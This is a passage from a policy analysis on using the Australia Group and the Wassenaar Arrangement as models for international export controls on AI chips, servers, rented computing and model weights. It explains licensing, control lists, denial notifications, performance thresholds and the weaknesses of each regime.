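# The Australia Group as a model for export controls on AI chips and models

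## What export control clubs do and which AI items they could cover

The Australia Group is an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union whose members agree which chemical and biological exports need a government licence. It is one of four export control regimes, which are groups of states that agree on what to license and how, and then each implement the agreement under their own laws. Since 2022 the United States and a few allies have put controls on the chips that train AI systems and on the machines that make those chips, mostly outside the four regimes. Some policymakers and researchers have therefore proposed a new club for AI. Whether the Australia Group is a good template for one depends on what a club does for its members and what an AI club would have to control.

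### The undercutting problem

A state achieves little by refusing a dangerous sale if another supplier makes it, because the buyer still gets the goods and the refusing state's exporter loses the business. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the research service of the US Congress, notes that such a control still has some effect, since having fewer sellers can raise the price for the buyer. Congress has worried about foreign suppliers replacing US ones since other countries rebuilt their industries after the Second World War. By 1969 it required the president to consider whether a product was available elsewhere before controlling it.

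The cost to a country of imposing an export control alone is less clear than exporters' complaints suggest. A review from 2000 estimated the direct losses from export controls at between 0.007% and 0.2% of US national income, and Casey finds few studies of the overall cost since. Satellites are the usual example of controls backfiring. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had pushed other countries, many of them allies, to build and sell their own space technology, though some analysts dispute this.

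Undercutting by foreign suppliers does the most damage when a government controls exports to keep goods out of somebody's hands. It matters less when the government wants to show disapproval or keep its own companies out of a trade. The US controls exports of AI chips to stop China from getting them. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea" or from Europe.

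An export control club gets suppliers to refuse sales together. Its members agree on one list of goods and tell each other when they refuse a sale. In the Australia Group, they also promise to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving it themselves. A refused buyer may still learn to make the goods itself. Casey also warns that tight coordination among a few states makes any unscrupulous supplier outside the group more important.

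### Licences, lists and checks

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. Since 19 November 2026, for example, a company has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Thai firm in Thailand. It must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying buyers that have American parent companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

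A control list sets out which goods need an export licence and defines them by technical parameters. All members of the Australia Group require licences for 89 chemicals that could be made into chemical weapons, for specific pathogens, and for certain chemical and biological equipment.

No list is complete, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or the government has told it of one. An ordinary industrial pump may need no licence until its seller learns that it is going into a missile programme. In October 2022 the United States applied a catch-all control to chipmaking. Goods that had not needed a licence now needed one if they were going to a Chinese plant for advanced chips, which for logic chips meant a manufacturing process of 16 nanometres or below. CSIS calls this a major change of policy because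 American end-use rules had until then dealt only with weapons of mass destruction. The catch-all rules of US allies mostly still cover only such weapons and military uses, so an AI club that wanted to rely on catch-all controls would have to ask many of its members to change their rules.

An end-use check establishes whether goods went where the buyer said they would. In the classic case, an official visits a factory to look for the licensed machine. For data centres, the United States now assigns part of this work to the exporter. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, the exporter should obtain records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns them, and must treat missing information as a warning sign to resolve before shipping. Such checks are a weak point in chip controls. Ansari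 (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

### Four regimes and no treaty

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods. It is the existing regime most relevant to AI chips because its dual-use list has categories for electronics and computers.

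None of the four clubs is based on a treaty of its own. Participants in the Australia Group take on no legally binding obligations, and the group says its effectiveness depends on a shared commitment and the strength of each country's measures. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state makes its own decisions to approve or refuse exports. A member that ignores the control list breaks a political promise, but the other members cannot take it to court and have no agreed penalty to impose.

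This looseness is useful. Governments can join a regime without ratifying anything, and Casey notes that US administrations have not sought formal approval from Congress to take part in existing regimes. States outside a regime can copy its lists, and many do, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The EU bases its own dual-use law on them.

A regime can do no more than its members' laws allow. CSIS found that all US allies license the goods on the regimes' lists and that most can add items of their own. Their powers to restrict exports to particular companies are much weaker. The EU and its member states have no such power in export control law and must use sanctions instead, while Japan's list covers only firms tied to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses. All four regimes work by consensus, so one member can keep an item off a regime's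 list.

In principle, any state can join the four regimes if it accepts the conditions and the members agree to admit it, and the regimes' controls do not name a target country. Casey contrasts them with restricted groups such as CoCom, the Cold War committee through which most NATO countries, Japan and Australia withheld goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states until 1994. Modeling AI controls on the Australia Group means choosing the open form, at least on paper. Since 2022, the controls on AI chips have looked more like CoCom's, with a few suppliers and a named target.

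### From chipmaking machines to model access

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", though older regulations can keep their wording, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. In American official texts, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. So when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it meant AI chips and the computers that hold them.

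Most proposals to control AI start with computing hardware. Ansari gives the usual reasons: large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, a state can shut a buyer out of the market for advanced chips, and computing power can be counted. These advantages weaken along the supply chain from chipmaking machines to the finished AI model.

**Chipmaking equipment.** Suppliers export heavy industrial machinery, then send spare parts and service engineers over the following years. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips. Japanese and American firms make much of the other equipment. Knowledge can also be exported, and since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods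 involved don't need one.

**AI chips** are processors used to train or run large AI models and powerful enough to fall under export controls. They are small enough to fit in a suitcase. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer. Several governments therefore have a chance to stop a shipment, but no single government controls every step.

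The United States measures these chips by total processing performance (TPP). The figure is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, as does one that performs 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful merely because it works on shorter numbers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. The thresholds for requiring a licence have changed several times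 since 2022.

**Servers.** Exporters mostly ship chips inside computers. A common server design holds eight AI chips, so 12 million TPP equals about 94 H100 servers. American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell these servers, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build many of them. An exporter could avoid a control that covered only chips by shipping them inside computers, so the American list has one entry for chips (3A090) and another for computers containing them (4A090).

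**Rented computing.** A customer can also use chips over a network without moving them, so that only data and results cross the border. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known suppliers, but smaller operators also rent out chips, including in Southeast Asia. By the mid-2020s US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but apparently let them rent the same chips in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence is still for the hardware. Chips already installed in a data centre can also come under the requirement if it later starts serving such a customer, but somebody has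 to notice the new customer.

**Model weights.** The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run it. They are stored as files, often totaling hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and someone can send a copy abroad while the owner keeps the original. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. Other developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish theirs for anyone to download, which leaves no later shipment to license. The United States put the weights of some unpublished models on its control list in January 2025 but never enforced the entry, and BIS deleted it in the November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

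**Access to a model.** Most users never hold a model's weights. They send questions to the developer's computers and receive answers. The main suppliers are the companies that train the leading closed models. These suppliers keep more control than a seller of chips does, since they can close an account at any time, but there is no shipment for customs officers to inspect. The supplier has to find out who the customer is and where they are, and the customer may have reasons to hide both.

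### Reaching foreign suppliers without a club

The United States can also counter undercutting without other countries' agreement, through its foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or if they are made with equipment that is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can therefore need a US licence for export to a third country, even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. It counted chips made with American machines as American, which CSIS interprets as covering effectively every chip in the world.

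No US ally has a comparable rule. CSIS thinks the US rule does not make a club unnecessary, even for hardware, because other countries control some of the most important steps in production and the American strategy fails unless their governments are willing to act and able to enforce. If that is right, the suppliers still need some form of agreement. The Australia Group offers one that has run since 1985, with a common list, shared refusals, catch-all controls and decisions by consensus. Its members designed these features for chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment. The question is which of them would work for lithography machines and chips, and which for rented computing time and model weights.

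## The Australia Group: common lists and shared refusals

The Australia Group grew out of Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used them, and that at least some of the ingredients had come through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Firms in several Western countries had supplied equipment and precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons. Some of these goods were commonplace, such as thiodiglycol, which Iraq made into mustard gas and textile firms used heavily at the time, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA. Several governments responded with export controls, but each chose its own, and buyers began to exploit the differences. Australia proposed a meeting of the countries that had introduced controls, and 15 of them met in Brussels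 with the European Commission in June 1985.

The Group developed its rules over several years. In 1989 it only suggested that members control the 50 chemicals on its "warning list". In 1991 members agreed to control all 50 worldwide and added lists of biological organisms and equipment, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They adopted formal guidelines for licensing decisions in 2002. SIPRI judged that the Group had been the loosest of the export control regimes until then.

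### How an item gets onto a list

The Group keeps five common control lists, which cover chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Members hold a plenary meeting each year, usually in Paris, and normally meet once more between plenaries. Australia permanently chairs the Group, and its foreign ministry runs a small secretariat.

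Members do most of their work on the lists in meetings smaller than the plenary, according to *The Australia Group at 40*, by the SIPRI researcher Brockmann (2025). Technical experts from member governments discuss new science and equipment at the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. Proposals from this and other subgroups go to the Implementation Meeting, where licensing and policy officials decide on them by consensus, usually without needing the plenary's approval. Two further meetings deal with enforcement cases and with intelligence about particular countries and smuggling networks.

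The Australia Group publishes four factors that members weigh when they consider adding, changing or removing an item:

- whether anyone has used, made or sought it for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
- whether a control could be expected to hinder weapons programmes
- whether governments could apply and enforce the control at a reasonable cost

A dangerous item may stay off the list if controlling it would do little good or if officials could not realistically enforce the control. Members can consider other factors too.

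Adding an item to the control lists can be slow, as it was for peptide synthesizers, which are machines that build chains of amino acids. Newer models can make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins under US control are longer than that, so better synthesizers increase the risk that someone could make one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The bureau consulted American industry about a control in 2022, when several companies voiced fears about it, and proposed one in April 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). The Australia Group agreed to control the machines in June 2024. The American control took effect that December, more than two years after the first consultation.

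Members can also adopt a change between meetings through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. They used it for some changes after their February 2020 meeting and for another after a virtual meeting in May 2021.

Each government then has to write the new entry into its own law. The European Union merges the lists of all four regimes into one, and the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks entries from the Australia Group with the letter A. The time this takes varies even within one country. The United States took four months to enact the February 2020 decisions, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020), but 22 months to enact a February 2023 decision on toxic gas monitors.

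The gas monitor decision also shows that members can share a threshold and still apply it differently. The list covered monitors that could detect chemical warfare agents below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, but members disagreed about instruments whose background noise was close to that level. The Group therefore defined the minimum detection limit for most monitors as the lowest concentration that produces a signal more than three times the standard deviation of the signal from a blank sample. Without a common way of measuring, an exporter could need a licence for a monitor in one member state but not for the same monitor in another.

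### A refused fermenter

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms or cells. Drug companies use fermenters to make vaccines and other medicines, and a weapons programme could use one to grow anthrax. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters that have an internal volume of 20 litres or more and can work without releasing aerosols, and members require a licence to export them.

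Suppose a research institute in a country outside the Group orders a 50-litre fermenter from a Swiss manufacturer. The manufacturer applies for a licence, and Swiss officials assess the order under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). They consider whether the stated use makes sense, what is known about the country's biological activities, whether anyone involved has bought goods illicitly before, and how reliable any middlemen are. They must refuse if they judge that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. They find a significant risk of diversion and refuse the licence. Switzerland then sends the other members a confidential denial notification, which reports the refusal and the reasons for it.

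The institute now places the same order with a Japanese manufacturer. Under the Group's no-undercut commitment, Japan must consult Switzerland before granting the licence. The commitment applies because the orders are "essentially identical", which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and performance and the same consignee (the party receiving the goods). Swiss officials can then explain what worried them and perhaps share information that Japan did not have.

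Japan can still approve the sale. Switzerland has no veto, since the guidelines leave every licensing decision to the exporting government, and Japan does not have to persuade Switzerland or the other members that its decision is right. But Japan cannot approve the order without knowing about the refusal, and it would have to tell Switzerland directly that it was going ahead.

Several changes to the order would remove the duty to consult:

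- **A different recipient.** The institute could have a trading company order the fermenter, so that the consignee is no longer the same. Japanese officials should still look into the middleman and into earlier refusals to the end user, but they can do so without calling Switzerland.
- **A smaller fermenter.** A 15-litre model is not on the list. Switzerland could block it under its catch-all control, but the no-undercut commitment does not cover catch-all refusals. Members are only encouraged to share information about them.
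- **An old refusal.** The duty ends once Switzerland's refusal has expired or Switzerland has withdrawn it.
- **A supplier outside the Group.** The commitment binds members only. It does not extend to adherents, the outside states that declare they will follow the Group's guidelines and lists.

The Group tries to narrow some of these gaps. It advises governments to alert industry to fermenters below 20 litres, especially when a customer orders several or wants to combine them. The guidelines also tell members to stop buyers from evading the lists by buying a whole plant, or an unlisted machine whose main element is a removable listed component. Before approving the export of any listed item, a member should establish that the buyer does not plan to re-export it, that the buyer's government would control any re-export, or that nobody will pass the item on without the member's consent.

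The gap for catch-all refusals matters most when technology changes quickly. Until the Group lists a new machine, a government worried about it may have to rely on its catch-all control, and other members have no duty to consult before selling the machine.

### Why the members could agree

All members of the Group belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which ban these weapons. A member that refuses to export a fermenter because it might be used in a biological weapons programme is therefore fulfilling an existing duty, and in most cases the buyer's government has accepted the same ban. The Group is older than the chemical convention, whose negotiators finished in 1992, but the Geneva Protocol had prohibited the use of chemical weapons since 1925. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every state since 2004 to maintain export controls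 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. No comparable treaty forbids countries from training powerful AI models.

Most of the trade in these goods is civilian, so members can control it without giving up much business. The Australia Group's secretariat says in a World Trade Organization guide to export controls that members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons, and that the effect on total trade is minimal. It gives no figures, and a small effect on total trade could still mean long delays for an individual laboratory. But the claim is plausible, because a vaccine maker's records, customers and stated use usually distinguish it from a weapons programme. The Group has never tried to stop a country's whole chemical industry from growing.

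The items also change slowly. An older version of the biological equipment list, reproduced by the National Academies, covered fermenters of 100 litres or more. Members have since lowered the threshold to 20 litres, but the entry still describes a tank by its volume. A tank that was dangerous ten years ago is still dangerous, so a two-year wait for consensus does limited harm. The Group has more difficulty where equipment is changing. In early 2024, for instance, it had to extend its entry on centrifugal separators to disposable models, which are new to the market and increasingly common in drug manufacturing.

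Russia belongs to the other three regimes but not to the Australia Group. Brockmann finds that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has increasingly hindered those regimes, while the Australia Group has been the least directly affected. Its members have been able to name Russia openly. The Australia Group (2024) chair's statement listed Iran, North Korea and Syria as countries whose weapons activities members had discussed. The corresponding sentence in the Australia Group (2025) statement listed Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia could have blocked that wording if the Group had needed its consent.

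Many states outside the Group copy its lists. Resolution 1540 required them to have export controls, and the Group had already published technical parameters they could use. Brockmann reports that most states that have introduced control systems since 2004 use some version of the lists, often by adopting the EU's combined list. Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the lists without joining the Group. More suppliers therefore need licences, but these states do not receive the members' denial notifications or make the no-undercut commitment.

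### What is known about its effectiveness

Nobody has published a good measure of how many weapons programmes the Australia Group has stopped or slowed. The secretariat says that licensing has raised costs for would-be weapon makers and made companies more aware of the risks, but it is describing its own work. In 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, finished a 13-month study of all four multilateral export control regimes. Government and outside experts told it that the regimes had set standards for exports and kept dangerous goods from some governments, according to Boese, in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*. GAO doubted that the regimes' impact could be measured.

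The difficulty is partly that members keep denial notifications confidential, so outsiders cannot count the refusals or follow what the buyers did next. Even a complete record would leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. It would also be hard to tell whether a refused buyer gave up, found a supplier elsewhere or learned to make the item at home.

Export controls did not prevent Syria from having a chemical arsenal. The Group's members named Syria as a concern in 2011, and it went on to use chemical weapons repeatedly in its civil war. In May 2026 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical treaty, reported a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment there. The controls may have made the arsenal smaller or more expensive, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

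The evidence on how the Group's procedures work is better, and some of it is unfavourable. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, GAO found that regime members did not all share complete and timely information about their licensing decisions. This seriously weakens the no-undercut commitment. If Switzerland takes months to report that it refused to export the fermenter, Japan may approve the order in good faith before it learns of the refusal. GAO's *Nonproliferation* recommended clear standards for reporting refusals, more information about sensitive exports that members had approved, and an automated system for the Australia Group. The Group's members agreed in 2006 to develop their electronic information system further. GAO's findings are now 24 years old and cover four regimes together, so they are weak evidence about how quickly the Group's members report refusals today.

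GAO's example of a member breaking its commitments came from the nuclear regime, where Russia had exported nuclear fuel to India. The Australia Group could not punish such a breach either, and has relied on choosing members that are unlikely to commit one.

### Slow decisions, stalled membership and doubts about legitimacy

Brockmann's study, published for the Group's fortieth anniversary, is broadly sympathetic but identifies problems that have built up over the past decade. Outside observers often complain that the Group is slow to control new technologies. It meets at most twice a year, needs consensus and gets little attention from senior politicians. It has not had a major reform in ten years. Its response to Novichok nerve agents is an example of the delay. After an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, members discussed the agents at that June's plenary but did not add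 the precursors to the list until February 2020.

Brockmann replies that the Australia Group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other three regimes. He also thinks some of the delay is justified. When a technology is still developing, experts may not know which technical feature separates the dangerous version from the harmless one, and governments don't want to cut off useful research or lose sales before they have agreed on the risk. Many governments prefer to warn companies and use catch-all controls in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence for chemicals and laboratory equipment, but it depends on catch-all controls, which the no-undercut commitment does not cover.

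Membership has nearly stopped growing. The Group had 30 member states by 1996 and grew to include every EU country, but since 2007 only Mexico (in 2013) and India (in 2018) have joined. Applicants must:

- belong to both weapons treaties
- make, export or tranship listed goods
- control every item on the lists and punish violations
- be able to handle confidential denial notifications

A candidate first expresses interest, and members decide whether to open proceedings. If they do, they examine the full application, and all of them must agree to admit the candidate. No candidate is exempt from the membership criteria. Brockmann wants the Group to keep the criteria but recruit more actively, especially among emerging economies with large biotechnology industries and mature export controls.

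Since 2014, states that don't want full membership, or can't get it, have been able to declare themselves adherents. They need no one's approval, and no one checks whether they comply. Kazakhstan was the only adherent for ten years. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, while others think they already meet their treaty duties and would gain nothing by adhering. The Group has offered adherents briefings and help with their controls, but its website does not list these benefits. Brockmann recommends that the Group list them and cite research suggesting that countries with good controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade.

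States have questioned the Group's legitimacy since it was founded. Non-aligned states argued that the chemical treaty's promise of economic cooperation ruled out extra barriers to trade in chemicals. Members answered that controls helped them comply with the treaty's ban on assisting weapons programmes. An Indian commentary by IDSA (2008) recalled complaints that the Group was informal and somewhat secretive, and its reputation as a Western club. India joined in 2018. The argument resumed at the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. China had tabled the resolutions, and many states understood them as criticism of the regimes. No member of the Group voted for them, although India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, then the only adherent, voted for all three.

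The Group has responded to criticism mainly by being open about its rules. It publishes the lists, the factors for listing and the membership criteria, but keeps its discussions and refusals secret. Brockmann thinks it should publish more practical guidance, since the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish much more than it does. This would help states that have copied the lists and now have to apply them, but it would not answer the more basic complaint that a self-selected group writes rules that affect countries with no vote on them.

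Brockmann also points to the Group's reliance on Australia. A permanent chair preserves experience and spares members a yearly search for a volunteer, which has troubled other regimes. But Australia bears most of the cost, and other members may leave the work to it. Another risk is that states are adopting more controls alone or in small groups, including controls on AI. The Australia Group often needs the same officials who attend these other forums, and technical discussion may become split among them all.

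### The June 2026 plenary

Members met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026. They updated the control lists, promised more outreach to other countries and again named Russia, Iran and North Korea as concerns, according to the chair's statement by the Australia Group (2026). They also welcomed Albania and Montenegro, which in 2025 became the first countries to declare their adherence since Kazakhstan in 2015. The new adherents give the Group some momentum, but both are small, and neither is the sort of biotechnology exporter or shipping hub whose controls would make the most difference.

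The 2026 statement says only that members discussed AI along with other emerging technologies and noted its benefits and risks. The 2025 statement used almost the same words, and members also discussed AI in 2024. Neither statement announced a control on AI models, though some researchers want the Group to address weapons developed with AI's help.

The Australia Group's existing lists would cover few biological design models. The biological equipment list controls software only where an entry specifically mentions it, such as software that designs genetic elements and builds them on a listed DNA synthesizer. The list also exempts software that anyone may pass on without restriction, so a biological design model released on those terms would be exempt even if it could help someone make a listed toxin.

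## The Wassenaar Arrangement: chips and computers under a consensus rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement already does part of what an AI chip club would do, since its 42 members license exports of electronics and computers from a common list. It took its first list from CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, but did not adopt CoCom's named target or its veto over members' exports. Its record shows how well lists keep up with fast-moving technology, and how a consensus rule works when one member is at odds with most of the others.

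### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom ran from 1950 to March 1994. It had seventeen member states but no treaty or charter, and its staff of about 30 worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. A government that wanted to sell a listed machine to Poland had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale.

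CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls on the communist bloc, made little sense once the bloc had collapsed. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, and that November CoCom's members decided to close it. They kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, so several of CoCom's former targets helped to found the new body. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus. The 33 members finished the founding document that July, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). India became the 42nd member in 2017, and no country has joined since.

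Under its founding document, the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members promise to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, a much vaguer aim than the Australia Group's. No treaty bans fast computers or most conventional arms, so each member must judge for itself which accumulations are destabilising.

Members disagreed on how far the list committed them. A footnote in the *Basic Documents* records that Russia and Ukraine view it as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. France shared that reservation until 2009.

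### Reporting refusals after the sale

The Arrangement has a general list of dual-use goods and, within it, a Sensitive List and a Very Sensitive List. When a member refuses to export a sensitive item, it should tell the others who the buyer was and why it refused, within 30 days if possible and 60 at most. For other goods on the general list, members report their refusals only as totals, twice a year. The suggested contents of these reports include the item, the destination country and the number of licences refused, but not the buyer's name. So an official in Tokyo who reads that Germany refused three licences for a type of machine tool cannot tell whether an order she is reviewing comes from one of the same buyers.

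The larger difference from the Australia Group is that Wassenaar doesn't require a member to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a laser on the Sensitive List to a research institute outside the Arrangement, and the institute orders the same laser from a South Korean company. If the item were a fermenter, the Australia Group's rules would require South Korea to consult Germany before approving the sale. Under Wassenaar's rules, South Korea can approve the sale and notify the other members up to 60 days later, when the institute may already be using the laser. The duty to notify covers only items on the two sensitive lists and refusals from the previous three years.

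Wassenaar's rules also apply only to exports to non-members. Russia is a member, so another member that refuses to sell it a computer has no duty to report the refusal.

Wassenaar's rules are better than they look because they set a deadline for reporting refusals and require members to report the sensitive exports they have approved, though only as totals. Members can see from these totals whether another supplier is sending many sensitive goods to a country, but the totals come too late to stop a particular sale. Timing would matter a great deal for AI chips, which a buyer can use or resell as soon as they arrive.

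### The computer threshold

A control list for computers needs a performance threshold that separates dangerous machines from ordinary ones. CoCom and the early Wassenaar Arrangement set theirs in millions of theoretical operations per second, and mass-market computers soon reached those limits. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its Power Mac G4, because the desktop computer was fast enough to fall under American export restrictions.

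In the mid-2000s members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), which they still use. It adds up the speeds of all the processors in a computer after giving each a weight:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the peak number of 64-bit floating-point operations that a processor can do per second, in trillions. Scientists use these high-precision calculations to simulate things like weather or nuclear explosions. W is 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. It is 0.3 for all other processors. APP is measured in weighted teraflops. A computer with 100 non-vector processors that each perform 2 trillion such operations a second has an APP of 100 × 2 × 0.3, or 60 weighted teraflops.

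The threshold began at 0.75 weighted teraflops. Members had raised it to 8 by the end of 2013 and 29 by the end of 2017, and in December 2022 they raised it to 70. The computer in the example would have exceeded the limit in 2021 but falls below it now. The threshold rose about 93-fold in 17 years, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

Members kept raising the threshold because ordinary processors kept getting faster. A fixed threshold would soon have required licenses for common office servers, which many companies make and sell in large numbers. The control would also have achieved less each year, since a buyer could link many small computers instead of importing one large one. The Australia Group's members, by contrast, could lower their fermenter threshold without covering a growing share of ordinary trade.

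A threshold that keeps rising can only delay a buyer's access to a given level of computing. A machine of 5 weighted teraflops is just as useful for designing a warhead now as it was in 2006, when it was far above the limit. The delay may still be worthwhile if the buyer's rivals use the time to stay ahead. The Australia Group, by contrast, aims to keep certain goods out of weapons programmes permanently.

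APP is also a poor measure of a computer's usefulness for AI, so an AI club that adopted Wassenaar's existing threshold would control the wrong computers. APP counts only 64-bit operations, but developers train and run most large AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Two computers with the same APP can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they train a model, and a chip designer can cut 64-bit performance to save space without making the chip worse for AI. The American measure, total processing performance, also counts operations on shorter numbers.

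Agreeing a change to the control list and then putting it into national law both take time. Members settle the list at one plenary a year, and adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written in late 2024. The US Bureau of Industry and Security took just over five months to enact the decisions of December 2014 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015), more than ten months for those of December 2022 (*Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments*, 2023), and 14 months for most of those of December 2021 (*Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). These delays are tolerable for metal-cutting machines, but AI chip designers usually release a new generation every year or two, so a chip could be out of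 date before all members required a licence for it.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 members agreed to control certain tools for hacking and for monitoring internet traffic. Journalists and campaigners had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Members defined "intrusion software", roughly, as software designed to evade a computer's defences and either take data from it or make its programs run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

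Legitimate security work involves the same technology. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its maker did not intend. Spyware companies use exploits to break into phones, and security researchers write them to prove to software makers that a flaw is real. If the researcher and the software maker were in different countries, the researcher could have needed an export licence to explain the problem. A company could also have needed one to share details of an attack with its own engineers abroad. Waiting for a licence would have given attackers more time to use the flaw.

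The EU put the control into its law at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version in May 2015, and security researchers and technology companies objected strongly. NTI records that by March 2016 the US government accepted that it would have to renegotiate the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

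The members' mistake was partly one of drafting, which they corrected. The harder problem was that spyware makers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Officials can tell something about what a fermenter's owner can do with it from its volume, but an exploit works the same way for everyone. Members solved this by exempting certain activities instead of changing a technical parameter, so licensing officials and exporters have to consider why somebody is sharing the technology. An entry for AI models that can find software flaws would raise the same problem.

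Members can limit the damage from an uncertain control by giving it an expiry date. They had done this for sub-orbital craft, technology used to intercept communications and digital investigation tools, but made these controls permanent in 2022, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's review of that year. Expiry dates suit a body that decides by consensus because a single member can end a bad control by objecting to its renewal, whereas repealing a permanent control requires every member's agreement.

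### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Members could still agree on chip controls shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine divided them in February 2022. In December 2021, they added controls on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced processors.

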